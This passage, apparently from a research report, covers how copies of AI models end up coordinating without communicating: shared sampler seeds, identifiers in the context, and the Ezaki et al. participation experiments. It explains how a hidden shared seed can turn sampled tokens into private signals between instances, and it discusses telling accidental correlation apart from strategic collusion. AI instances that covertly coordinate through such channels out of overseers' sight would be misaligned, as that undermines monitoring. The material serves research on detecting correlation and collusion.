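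In the example with three items, Bob's probabilities are all equal, so he simply takes the item with the smallest $E_i$. Alice takes the smaller of the first two. They match unless $E_3$ is the smallest of the three, which happens a third of the time. Gumbel sampling therefore succeeds with probability 2/3, the highest that any method could achieve. In general, the probability of a match is

$$\sum_j \frac{1}{\sum_i \max(p_i/p_j,\; q_i/q_j)},$$

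where the outer sum runs over the items that both parties might draw. With only two items, this always equals the ceiling $1-D$.

No protocol, including Gumbel sampling, can reach the ceiling for every pair of distributions. *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling* (Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues, 2016) proved that the guarantee of $(1-D)/(1+D)$ is the best possible in the worst case.

Daliri and colleagues give a shorter proof for distances of the form $1/d$, where $d$ is a whole number. For $D = 1/2$, the proof uses three distributions over three items, each of which splits its probability evenly between two items and leaves out a different third one. Three people run the same protocol with the same random numbers, one on each distribution. Each item is left out of one distribution, so the three people can't all draw the same item, and at most one of the three pairs can match at a time.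 The pairs' probabilities of matching therefore add up to at most 1, so at least one pair matches no more than a third of the time, which equals the guarantee.

The parties can match more often than in the worst case if they know more about how their distributions are related. Bavarian and colleagues describe a protocol by Ronald Rivest for two people who each choose uniformly from their own list. The lists are equally long, have exactly one item in common and together cover all the options. With five items on each list and nine options in total, the two people choose the same item one time in nine using the standard method and at least one time in five using Rivest's.

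These limits also assume that each party keeps to a fixed distribution. Instances that know they should match, and know which options they share, can change their probabilities instead. If Alice and Bob in the example both always took item 1, they would match every time without random numbers.

### Turning a hidden seed into a private signal

A token drawn with the shared seed can serve as a signal, because the sampler adds each token to the context and the instance then reads it. With the right convention, such tokens can do something that a printed shared draw can't.

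Suppose two instances with known roles and the same seed are about to play Chicken. Before acting, each writes one word, either "heads" or "tails". The row player writes "heads" with probability 1/3 and the column player with probability 2/3. By convention, the row player dares on "heads" and the column player dares on "tails". With two options, Gumbel sampling reaches the ceiling, so the column player writes "heads" whenever the row player does. Only three outcomes can occur, each with probability 1/3:

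| Row writes | Column writes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Only the row player dares |
| Tails | Tails | Only the column player dares |
| Tails | Heads | Both yield |

Aumann's device with A, B and C produces this same pattern, which gives each player an average payoff of 5. A row player that has written "tails" can't tell which word the other has written, so its word works as a private signal. A random number printed in both contexts would reveal both moves. Changing the probabilities of "heads" to 1/4 and 3/4 gives the best device for Chicken, with an average payoff of 5.25 each.

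This arrangement is hard to set up because the instances must know that their seeds match, write the word at the same step, and give the two words the intended probabilities. A developer who could do all this could more easily put a private recommendation in each context.

### What shared seeds do to language models

Daliri and colleagues tested Gumbel sampling on two models from Google's 2024 Gemma 2 series, one with 27 billion parameters and one with 2 billion. They compared different models reading the same text because they were studying *speculative decoding*, in which a small model drafts tokens and a large one checks them. The same mathematics applies to one model reading different texts, because only the two sets of probabilities matter. For each query, they took the two models' probabilities at 32 successive tokens and drew 20,000 pairs of samples at each token. Gumbel sampling produced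 matching tokens more often than weighted MinHash throughout, and its match rate was often close to the ceiling.

*Speculative Coupled Decoding for Training-Free Lossless Acceleration of Autoregressive Visual Generation* (2025) extends the method to image generation and also comes close to the ceiling. Rowan, Phan and Khisti (2025) extend it in *Gumbel-max List Sampling for Distribution Coupling with Multiple Samples* by letting one party draw several samples and counting a success if any of them matches. They used Qwen 2.5-7B as the large model and Qwen 2.5-0.5B to write the drafts. On a set of maths problems, eight drafts gave 4.78 tokens per call to the large model, compared with 4.16 from the single-draft method of Daliri and colleagues.

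Shared seeds can also make comparisons between models fairer, since no model gets luckier draws than another. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) found that sharing a seed cut the number of samples needed by up to 75% when two models were similar. When the models were very different, their scores had essentially no correlation, so sharing a seed made no difference.

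In these experiments the models read the same prompt. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, looked at what happens when the prompts have nothing to do with each other. They used vLLM, a popular program for running models, which samples by the Gumbel method. If a developer gives it one seed for a whole batch of prompts, every request gets the same random draws. The draw for a token depends only on the seed, the step and the token's number in the vocabulary. If a token has probability $p$ and its draw is $x$, the sampler picks it with probability

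$$e^{-x(1-p)/p}.$$

A token with an unusually small draw of 0.01 is chosen about 91% of the time in every text where it has a 10% probability at that step.

Liu and Han had five small models continue the openings of thousands of unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs. The models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B, StableLM-3B, StableLM-2-1.6B, and SmolLM3-3B. When all requests shared one seed, 6% to 9% of the continuations began with the same three words as another continuation, compared with at most 0.3% when each request had its own seed.

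Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found a similar effect in multiple-choice tests of Qwen2.5-7B. When all the questions in one run shared a seed, a draw that favoured the letter B favoured it in many questions at once. The model therefore tended to get questions with the same correct letter right or wrong together. The shared seed didn't change the chance of a correct answer to any single question, so nobody could have detected it from one question alone.

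Training can make such an accident last. Liu and Han fine-tuned StableLM-2-1.6B on its own texts for three generations, using the same shared seed each time. By the end, one phrase appeared in nearly every text. When they then gave each request its own seed, 46% of the texts still opened with that phrase. Training had built the sampler's accident into the weights, so it could work as a convention without a shared seed.

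### Why long texts drift apart

Two instances that almost always agree on the next token may still write different texts. If they match on each token with probability 0.99, given that all earlier tokens matched, they write the same 100 tokens about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$) and the same 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 tries.

Once one token differs, the instances read different contexts, so the distance $D$ between their next-token probabilities tends to grow. If one text also becomes a token longer than the other, the draw that one instance uses for a word goes to a different word in the other. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that reusing a seed isn't enough to reproduce the draws when the inputs have different lengths.

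Chatzi and colleagues solved this problem by storing the state of the random number generator at each step. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about Captain Lyra, changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence, and regenerated the rest with the same random draws. The next sentence was identical, but then the stories diverged. Lyra's island fades away and leaves her with nothing, while Maeve gets back her lost love. Across 2,000 prompts, texts generated with the same draws were more alike on average than texts generated with fresh draws.

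Coordination depends on the final action, and two instances may word their reasoning differently but still both decide to yield. However, current models usually reason at length before they act, and by then a shared seed may no longer be aligning their draws. In that case, how often they agree depends mainly on how strongly their weights favour the same action in both contexts.

### When identical requests give different answers

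At temperature zero, the sampler always takes the most likely token, so the seed has no effect and every run of the same prompt should give the same text. In September 2025, Horace He tested this for Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. He ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, with 1,000 tokens per run. The runs gave 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

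All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 runs started "Queens, New York" and 8 started "New York City". Two runs picked at random would agree on that token about 98% of the time, but on the full text less than 8% of the time.

The cause is a combination of rounding and server traffic. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The *kernels*, small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. This shifts the tokens' scores slightly, which can change which of two nearly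 tied tokens the model outputs.

He showed that repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result every time. This was evidence against the common explanation that the differences came from the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel processors finish their work. When he switched to *batch-invariant* kernels, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The change also made the model slower. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

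Two copies in the same batch may match more often than copies on different servers. *CoRun* (2026) reports that most of the optimized kernels in its system give a token the same result at any position in a batch of the same shape. Rounding would then affect copies in the same batch in the same way.

Batch-invariant kernels have spread quickly, but they don't yet make every system reproducible. vLLM and SGLang, a similar program, now have deterministic modes. *Vosti* (2026) tested these modes while varying the batch size, how the server split long prompts and whether it reused earlier computation. Both modes still produced mismatched token scores in some cases.

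Speed has been the other obstacle. In an example in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling ten ordinary requests produces 845 tokens per second. Adding one request that needs deterministic output forces the whole batch onto slower kernels and cuts the total to about 415. This slowdown may soon matter less. In *Detent* (2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues built a batch-invariant system that takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a standard server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. They tested it on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

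### Who can set a seed

The developer who sends the requests chooses the seed, if the provider allows it. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* describes the seed setting as a beta feature that doesn't guarantee identical results. Each response can include a fingerprint of the server's configuration, which helps developers notice changes that might affect the output. OpenAI recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects, but users in a thread on its developer forum, *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, say that the seed setting works only with the older interface.

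Microsoft calls its version a preview and warns that responses are generally less deterministic when the developer allows longer output. One would expect this if each token adds another chance of a mismatch. Neither company says how a shared seed affects requests with different contexts.

Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights on their own server controls the sampler completely, but may share a seed across prompts by accident. If a developer sets a seed in vLLM to make an experiment repeatable and then submits a list of prompts under that setting, every prompt gets the same random draws. Liu and Han note that Hugging Face's generate function, another common tool, keeps the draws in a batch independent. They recommend giving each request its own seed, which removes the correlation and keeps the experiment repeatable.

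## Timestamps and identifiers in the context

An instance cannot read its sampler seed, but it can read the dates and reference numbers that developers put in its context. These values could coordinate instances as a traffic light coordinates drivers, even though nobody intended them as signals. In September 2026, researchers at the University of Tokyo tested what reasoning models do with them. Groups did badly when all their members saw the same identifier, and even worse when the identifiers were different but began with the same digits.

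### Dates, record numbers and UUIDs

Claude's website and mobile apps give the model the current date at the start of every conversation, according to Anthropic's *System Prompts* page. The date is not added automatically to requests that developers send directly. OpenAI includes a line for the current date in even the simplest system message for its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download.

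Developers don't always control the date in a model's context. In a forum thread from February 2026, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer describes telling four models to behave as though it were February 6. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models did so. GPT-5 mini gave the date as February 12, because its context also contained a system message with that date, which the developer had not written. Another forum user, dmarkin, reports in *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06* that GPT-5.4 has a built-in date.

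A date is nearly a public signal, since instances that run on the same day usually read the same one. Two instances whose users want the last seat on a flight could use the date to take turns, with one booking on odd days and the other on even days. They would need a shared convention and known roles, and the method would fail if one started before midnight and the other after. Outsiders could also use the date to predict who would book, so a team can't use it as a secret random draw.

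Instances that handle business records also receive identifying numbers. GitHub numbers the issues in each software project, and the customer-service program Zendesk numbers its tickets in sequence. Two instances working on the same ticket receive the same number, whether or not either has been told about the other.

Many programs use a *UUID* (universally unique identifier) instead. This is a 128-bit number, which programs write as 32 hexadecimal digits, with the letters a to f standing for 10 to 15. A program can create one without asking a central registry, and it will almost certainly differ from every other. Davis, Peabody and Leach, in *RFC 9562*, the internet standard for UUIDs, describe several versions, two of which matter here:

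- In version 4, 122 bits are random and the other six mark the format.
- In version 7, the first 48 bits count the milliseconds since the start of 1970, and the rest are mostly random.

Version 7 UUIDs exist because databases work faster when new records have identifiers in order of creation. Two created in the same millisecond are different, but their first 12 digits are identical.

Like the private random numbers in the four-task example, a UUID distinguishes an instance from the others but doesn't give it a role.

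### The participation game

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, used a different game from their earlier experiment with two roads. Each instance reads that it belongs to a group and must choose whether to participate. It cannot see the other instances' choices or communicate with them. If $f$ is the fraction of the group that participates and $q$ is a target, the group's goal is to make the expected value of $(f-q)^2$ as small as possible. In the group tests, $q$ was 1/3 and each group had four members. A group of four can't hit this target exactly:

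| Number who participate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.111 | 0.007 | 0.028 | 0.174 | 0.444 |

Suppose each of $n$ instances participates independently with probability $p$. Then $f$ has an average of $p$ and a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. The expected loss is the variance plus the squared distance between the average and the target:

$$L = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (p-q)^2.$$

With $n = 4$ and $p = q = 1/3$, the second term is zero and the loss is $(2/9)/4 = 1/18$, or about 0.056. Ezaki and colleagues use this as their reference for independent choice. Independent instances can reach a slightly lower loss by participating slightly less often, because this reduces the variance by more than it adds in bias. The best value, $p = 5/18$, gives a loss of 0.053.

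If the group agreed on roles so that exactly one designated instance participated, the loss would be $(1/4 - 1/3)^2 = 1/144$, or about 0.007, an eighth of the reference.

The prompt included an irrelevant subject line about stationery and, in most conditions, one line with an identifier or a number. Nothing indicated whether any other instance had the same identifier or number. The prompt contained no assigned roles, no instruction to choose randomly and no mention of the group's size.

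### The rules that single instances follow

Before testing groups, Ezaki and colleagues looked for the rules that single instances used. An earlier trial had suggested two:

- **The threshold rule.** Divide the identifier by $2^{128}$ to get a fraction between 0 and 1, and participate if it is below $q$. An identifier that begins 382e is about 0.22, so at a target of 1/3 the instance participates. One that begins b482 is about 0.71, so it doesn't.
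- **The divisibility rule.** Participate if the identifier, read as a whole number, is divisible by $1/q$. At a target of 1/3, this means divisible by 3.

Either rule is a sensible way to act with probability 1/3 if the identifier is random and no other instance has it. To tell the rules apart, Ezaki and colleagues chose 64 identifiers so that the two rules agreed on half of them. They measured a rule's effect as the participation rate when the rule favoured participating, minus the rate when it didn't. An instance that always followed the rule would score 1, and one that ignored it would score about 0.

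OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 0.80 for the threshold rule, averaged over targets of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.68 at its low thinking setting, the one used for the groups. GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.32, leaning towards the divisibility rule, and GPT-6 Luna mixed the two rules. Claude Sonnet 5 used divisibility mainly at a target of 1/3. When Ezaki and colleagues turned reasoning off for Sol, Luna and Claude, none of the three followed either rule.

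The threshold rule was weaker at a target of 1/2, where splitting by odd and even numbers is another obvious option. At that target, 80% of the reasoning summaries that the companies' systems returned mentioned odd or even numbers, compared with 12% at a target of 1/3.

These rules largely replaced the sampler as the source of variation. When Ezaki and colleagues repeated a prompt exactly, Sol made the same decision for 92% of the identifiers and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 88%. Independent choices would have matched about half the time. Models from different companies also shared the rule. Given the same identifier and a target of 1/3 or less, Sol and the Gemini models agreed in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with 53% expected by chance.

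### What the groups did

On September 25, 2026, Ezaki and colleagues ran 64 groups of four for each model and condition. Each member was a separate request to the model. The conditions differed only in the identifying line. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for GPT-6 Sol and the second for Gemini 3.8 Flash:

| What each context contained | What it was in the game | Participation | Unanimous groups | Average loss |
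|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identifier | No signal and no role | 24%, 0% | 39%, 100% | 0.067, 0.111 |
| Its own random identifier | Independent private signal | 36%, 30% | 13%, 20% | 0.041, 0.047 |
| Its own random number from 0 to 1 | Independent private signal | 33%, 33% | 20%, 20% | 0.051, 0.051 |
| One random identifier for the whole group | Shared draw | 36%, 32% | 91%, 88% | 0.211, 0.192 |
| Its own version 7 UUID, all from one millisecond | Shared first digits, private last digits | 95%, 93% | 78%, 73% | 0.385, 0.368 |
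| A counter from 1 to 4 | Role without an agreed rule | 57%, 22% | 0%, 31% | 0.075, 0.043 |
| *Independent choice at 1/3* | | 33% | 21% | 0.056 |
| *One designated participant* | | 25% | 0% | 0.007 |

Private identifiers and numbers worked like separate coins. The instances were nearly deterministic, but their choices were independent because their identifiers were. The losses were slightly below 0.056, probably because the identifiers happened to divide these groups well. Ezaki and colleagues had predicted losses of 0.049 for Sol and 0.046 for Gemini, using the actual identifiers and the single-instance results.

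The random numbers produced the most consistent behaviour in the experiment. In all 768 answers, Sol, Gemini and Luna participated exactly when the number was below 1/3. They still couldn't approach 0.007, because an instance can't learn anything about the other instances' choices from an independent number.

When the contexts contained no identifier, all four were identical, and only the sampler could make the instances act differently. Sol's groups were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected by chance at its participation rate. Gemini never participated, so its loss was 1/9.

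In the earlier trial, summaries of the Gemini models' reasoning often contained the argument that identical agents with identical prompts make identical choices, so nobody should participate, because the group would lose 1/9 that way and 4/9 if everybody participated. This is close to Hofstadter's superrationality, but the argument covers only definite choices. If the instances had a way to randomize, a shared rule of participating with probability 5/18 would have roughly halved the loss, to 0.053.

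**Version 7 UUIDs.** In these groups, every instance had a different identifier, and nearly every instance participated. A version 7 UUID begins with the time in milliseconds, which in September 2026 is about 1/157 of its maximum of $2^{48}$. Every version 7 UUID from that month, read as a fraction of the maximum, is therefore far below 1/3, whatever its random digits are. The fraction will not pass 1/3 until about the year 4943.

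The first digits of the number were the same for every instance, but they hardly ever change, so they worked more like a fixed label than a changing signal such as a traffic light. The instances mistakenly used these digits instead of the random ones at the end, which could have given each instance a private source of randomness.

To confirm that the date was responsible, Ezaki and colleagues gave single instances identifiers from the first day of 2016, September 25, 2026 and the first day of 2036, which have values of about 1/194, 1/157 and 1/135. They also lowered the target to values between 1/120 and 1/220. At a target of 1/145, under the threshold rule, an instance should participate with the first two dates but not with the third. When the identifiers had no hyphens, Sol's answers fitted the rule at all 12 combinations of date and target. Sol participated in 95% of answers where the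 identifier was below the target and 0.5% where it was above. With hyphens, participation below the target fell to 38%. Gemini followed the same pattern less strongly. Without hyphens, it participated in 41% of answers below the target and 0% above.

A counter that numbers the instances from 1 to 4 gives each one a role, and several simple conventions would have turned those roles into a good plan. If only instance 1 participated, the loss would be 0.007. The divisibility rule would have worked just as well, because only one of the four numbers is divisible by 3.

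Sol's instance 3 participated in every group, instance 1 in 92% of them, instance 4 in 34% and instance 2 in 2%. The instances seem to have followed two conventions at once, one for numbers divisible by 3 and another for numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. In this condition, 88% of Sol's reasoning summaries mentioned remainders or divisibility. The instances could have used their numbers to divide up the work, but they had no agreement on how to do so, much like the copies that Yuan and colleagues labeled Leader and Follower without giving them a way to divide the targets.

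### Why a shared identifier made groups worse

Sharing an identifier left the average participation rate close to 1/3, so someone who checked only that rate would have seen nothing wrong. What changed was the spread. If all four instances always make the same choice, $f$ is either 0 or 1, and its variance is $p(1-p)$ instead of $p(1-p)/4$. At $p = 1/3$ the expected loss rises from 1/18 to

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{4}{9} + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{9} = \tfrac{2}{9} \approx 0.222.$$

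The observed losses of 0.211 and 0.192 are close to this and well above 0.111, the loss if nobody participates. The penalty for identical choices would be greater in a larger group, because independent choices would average out. With 100 instances, perfect agreement would make the loss 100 times as large as it would be with independent choices.

GPT-6 Luna depended less on the identifier, and sharing one harmed its results less. When a prompt was repeated, it made the same decision 63% of the time. Its groups with a shared identifier were unanimous 33% of the time and had a loss of 0.092.

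Ezaki and colleagues later split each group's loss into bias, the ordinary variance of separate choices, and covariance, or how far the choices moved together. With a shared identifier, covariance made up 0.153 of Sol's loss of 0.211, and bias almost none of it. With version 7 UUIDs, bias accounted for 97% of the loss. Better calibration would fix the bias but not the covariance.

The unanimous pattern is also not a correlated equilibrium. Suppose an instance reads a low identifier and knows that the other three have read it too and will participate. The group's loss is 0.444 if the instance joins them and 0.174 if it stays out. With a high identifier, the other three stay out, and the loss is 0.111 if the instance also stays out and 0.007 if it participates. In both cases it should do the opposite of what the rule prescribes. But if all four instances reason this way, they all switch and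 are unanimous again.

The instances in this experiment couldn't have reasoned that way reliably, because they didn't know that they shared the identifier. The identifier was therefore not quite a public signal. Each instance treated it as private, and the threshold rule works well for a private identifier.

Knowing more would not have helped the instances much, because a shared random draw can't improve on the best fixed rule when they all have the same goal. Without roles, their best plan was to ignore the identifier and each randomize separately.

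Zhang, Combes and Yang (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels*, make the same point about identical players in general, using copies of one AI model as an example: a shared random value can divide up roles only if the players already have labels. A shared identifier could therefore have been combined with the counters to pick a different participant each time.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a two-player device that gives a randomly chosen player a 0 and the other a 1. Like the dealt cards in the four-task example, it breaks the tie in a single use, although the players can't send each other information through it.

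A shared identifier is what is needed when the goal is to match. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* specification uses one to decide which records to keep when a request passes through many programs. If five programs each kept 1% of their records and chose independently, they would keep all five records of a request about once in 10 billion times, making the records nearly useless for following a request from start to finish. Under the specification, every program instead takes the same random value, for example from the last seven bytes of the request's identifier, and compares it with a threshold, so that their decisions are consistent. Sol and Gemini used almost the same rule, but here the goal is unanimity.

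### Changing the words around the number

The prompts called the identifier "agent_id", which suggests that it belongs to one agent. On September 27, Ezaki and colleagues ran the same 64 groups again, some with the field renamed "record_id". With the original name, sharing the identifier still raised the loss by 0.17 for both models. With the new name, it raised Sol's loss by about half as much, from 0.055 to 0.149, and 59% of groups were unanimous. For Gemini, the effect almost disappeared, but mainly because it now participated only 7% of the time.

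When each instance saw both its own agent identifier and a record identifier shared by the whole group, it used its own, and the loss stayed near its level with private identifiers. The models seem to treat an agent's identifier as a better source of randomness than a record's. In an earlier test that renamed the field and also shortened the prompt, 24% of Sol's reasoning summaries mentioned that the record or prompt might be the same for others, compared with none of the 73 summaries for the original name. Ezaki and colleagues warn that such summaries may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

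They also tried asking for what they wanted. One version of the prompt told every agent to participate with probability 1/3, "at random and independently of the other agents". The results depended on what else was in the context:

| What the context contained | GPT-6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No identifier | Participated 3% of the time | Never participated |
| Private identifier | Threshold effect of 0.67 | Threshold effect of 0.38 |
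| Shared identifier | 61% of groups unanimous (18% expected) | 69% of groups unanimous (40% expected) |

A shared identifier still raised the loss, by 0.12 for Sol and 0.06 for Gemini. The instruction gave a probability but no source of randomness. The instances kept using the identifier if they had one, and mostly stayed out if they didn't.

A random number that each instance could read worked far better, with 768 correct answers in the group test. In separate tests, Ezaki and colleagues asked models to choose customer requests at random for human review, and the choices were often predictable or too rare unless the prompt supplied a random number. They recommend using code that the developer trusts to generate a fresh number for each decision. In a group, each instance needs its own number, because one number copied to everyone would be another shared draw.

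Removing identifiers doesn't guarantee independence, because ordinary text can have a similar effect. In tests with Japanese prompts and no identifiers, Sol's choices depended on the irrelevant subject line. Reasoning lowered the loss more when the four members of a group had different subject lines than when they had the same one. Participation was associated with features of the subject line, such as whether its number of characters was divisible by 3. Ezaki and colleagues noticed these features only after collecting the data, but the association appeared again in three later runs with new Japanese subject lines and was close to zero for English ones.

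All the models in the study were closed, and most had no dated version, so the results apply to the systems that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were running between September 24 and 27, 2026. Each group had only four members, and each instance made a single decision without tools or memory. Ezaki and colleagues did not test mixed-model groups or system prompts that contained dates.

They fixed 89 predictions before collecting the data, and 21 failed. Four of the failures were the weak threshold effects at a target of 1/2. The 21 don't include their largest miss, which was on the counters, because they had set no pass mark for those. The counters are tiny when treated as 128-bit numbers, so the threshold rule predicted that nearly everyone would participate, with losses of 0.369 for Sol and 0.342 for Gemini. The actual losses were 0.075 and 0.043. The rules predict well how these models use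 long random identifiers, but not how they use numbers in general.

### Correlation without strategic intent

Instances that make the same choice in 91% of groups of four, without communicating, might appear to be colluding. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *primary* monoculture, in which agents act alike to begin with, from *strategic* monoculture, in which they become more or less alike because they are rewarded for it.

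The shared-identifier result looks like primary monoculture. Ezaki and colleagues had measured how often single instances participated with each kind of identifier, and predicted group losses of 0.197 for Sol and 0.185 for Gemini from those rates alone. The actual losses were 0.211 and 0.192. Four instances that each applied their usual rule, without planning to match, would produce the same pattern.

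The instances also had no reason to match. They shared one goal, and agreement made them worse at it. An instance with a shared identifier saw the same kind of prompt as one with a private identifier, so it couldn't have decided to coordinate in one case and not in the other.

The models do sometimes reason about their copies. When the Gemini models had no identifier, they argued for staying out based on what identical agents would do. This argument led to the same choice every time, so the copies agreed without any signal.

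To detect strategic coordination, an experimenter has to keep the inputs fixed and change the reward for matching. Ballestero and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two kinds of monoculture. They found that language models already act very much alike but, like people, also adjust how similar their choices are when the incentives change. The models matched each other extremely well when matching was rewarded, but were worse than people at making different choices when that was rewarded.

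## Public events and what instances know about each other

News of an election result or a central bank's interest-rate decision can reach thousands of instances within minutes, but each instance learns of events after its training only from its own context. While a developer can put the same date in every context, news arrives through searches and feeds, which may miss an event or describe it differently. To use an event as a shared signal, an instance must therefore judge whether the others have read the news and how they have understood it.

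### Events that matter only because people expect them to

Economists call a random event a *sunspot* if it can affect an economy only through people's expectations. David Cass and Karl Shell analysed such events in *Do Sunspots Matter?* (1983). The name recalls William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who thought that real sunspots drove business cycles by changing harvests. Unlike the sunspots in Jevons's theory, Cass and Shell's do not change anyone's harvest, tastes or wealth.

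A bank run shows how a sunspot can still matter. Suppose a bank has two depositors. If both leave their money in, each gets 3. If only one withdraws, the withdrawer gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If both withdraw, each gets 1. A depositor who thinks the other will stay with probability $q$ expects $3q$ from staying and $2q + (1-q) = 1 + q$ from withdrawing. Staying is therefore better if $q$ is above 1/2. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to stay, and also for both to withdraw.

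Suppose both depositors believe that people withdraw their money whenever the local football team loses. After a defeat, each expects the other to withdraw, so both do. This makes the belief true, even though football has no effect on the bank. If the team loses half its matches, each depositor averages 2, compared with 3 if they both ignored football. Because the match result is a public signal, it can only mix Nash equilibria, and that mix may well include the bad one.

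Cass and Shell showed that a sunspot has no effect in a competitive market if risk-averse traders agree on its probability and can all insure against it beforehand. It can matter if some people can't buy the insurance, for example because they are born too late.

In *Sunspots in the Laboratory* (2005), John Duffy and Eric Fisher produced sunspot equilibria experimentally. Their subjects traded an imaginary good whose value to them depended on whether the median price in that round was high or low, so a high price and a low price were both equilibria. Before trading, the subjects heard a random announcement, with no bearing on the payoffs, that the forecast was high or low.

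Prices followed the announcement in a call market, where traders submit bids and offers without seeing anyone else's. They followed it less reliably in a double auction, where traders could watch bids and offers arrive and see which price was emerging. The announcement also needed an obvious meaning. Traders could coordinate on "high" and "low", but announcements of sunshine or rain didn't help, because nobody knew which weather went with which price.

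Instances that act at the same time without communicating are like the call-market traders, who had no bids to watch. They may interpret the announcement more consistently than people do, since copies with the same weights would probably match "sunshine" to the same price.

### Common knowledge

The football result works as a signal only if each depositor expects the other to act on it. A depositor who saw the match has no reason to withdraw if she thinks the other depositor missed it, or if she thinks he saw it but believes she missed it. These doubts can continue to any depth. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, which rules out all such doubts.

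In 1976, Aumann found a way to identify common knowledge without checking an infinite list. An event is *self-evident* if everyone knows of it whenever it happens. A fact is common knowledge if a self-evident event that implies it has happened. For example, two people experience a self-evident event when they watch a match side by side, each in plain view of the other, but not when each watches at home.

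A developer could create a self-evident event by adding a sentence to every instance's context saying that all the instances have received the same text. If the sentence was true and the instances trusted it, any instance that read it would learn that the others had read it too. The groups that Ezaki and colleagues gave a shared identifier did not receive such a sentence.

News that instances find by searching is rarely self-evident, because one instance may read a result while another is working on a task that doesn't require a search. Two puzzles from the 1980s and earlier show how badly doubt about what others know can disrupt coordination.

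### The electronic mail game

In Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), two players each choose A or B. They get 1 each if both choose A on an ordinary day or both choose B on a special day. A player who chooses B alone loses 2 on any day, and all other payoffs are 0. Ordinary days are more common, and only the first player can see what kind of day it is.

On a special day, the first player's computer automatically emails the second player's computer, which confirms. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a small chance, say 1%, of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each player sees how many emails their own computer has sent. The exchange lasts 100 emails on average, so both players usually know very well that the day is special.

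Yet they never manage to choose B together. Rubinstein proved that if the first player chooses A on ordinary days, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose A every time, however many emails they have exchanged. The proof goes up one email at a time:

1. A second player who has received nothing is almost certainly facing an ordinary day, and so chooses A.
2. Suppose the first player has sent one email and received no confirmation. Either that email got lost, with probability 0.01, or the confirmation did, with probability $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$. The chance that the second player has received nothing is therefore $0.01/0.0199$, or about 50.3%. In that case the second player chooses A, so B would lose the first player about 0.5 on average even if the second player chose B in the other case. The first player chooses A.
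3. Suppose the second player has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. By the same sum, the confirmation is slightly more likely than not to have got lost. If it did, the first player is in the position described in step 2 and chooses A. The second player therefore chooses A too.

The same argument applies to any number of emails. To choose B, a player must have confidence $q$ of at least 2/3 that the other will too, because $q - 2(1-q)$ is negative for any smaller $q$. A player whose last email got no reply always has confidence below 1/2.

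Rubinstein found it hard to imagine that a player who had seen many emails go back and forth would still choose A. The result also depends on the confirmations. If the first computer sends a single email and the second never replies, the players can coordinate. The first player chooses B on special days and expects a payoff of $0.99 - 0.01 \times 2 = 0.97$. The second player chooses B if the email arrives, knowing that the first player has chosen B too. Instances that read the same news and cannot reply to one another are closer to this one-email case.

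### Two generals and a clock

The electronic mail game is related to an older puzzle from computer science, the *coordinated attack problem*. Two generals are camped on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses badly. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. A general who has neither sent nor received a message will not attack, and neither general will accept any risk of attacking alone.

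Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses explain in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990) why no plan lets two generals coordinate an attack through messages that may be lost. Suppose some plan works, and take the one that needs the fewest delivered messages. The general who sends the last message can't tell whether it arrives, and so attacks either way. The other general must then attack even if it doesn't arrive, since otherwise the first would attack alone. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the plan needed as few as possible. Attacking together requires common knowledge, which unreliable messages can't create.

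Halpern and Moses found that uncertain timing causes the same trouble even if every message arrives. Suppose a message takes either no time or exactly one minute. After a minute, the sender knows that the recipient has it. But the recipient can't tell whether the message was sent a minute ago or just now, and must wait a minute after receiving it to be sure that the sender knows it has arrived. Since the message may have taken a minute to arrive, the sender must wait two minutes after sending it to be sure that the recipient has waited that long. Every further layer of knowledge takes the sender another minute, so the sender and recipient never reach common knowledge.

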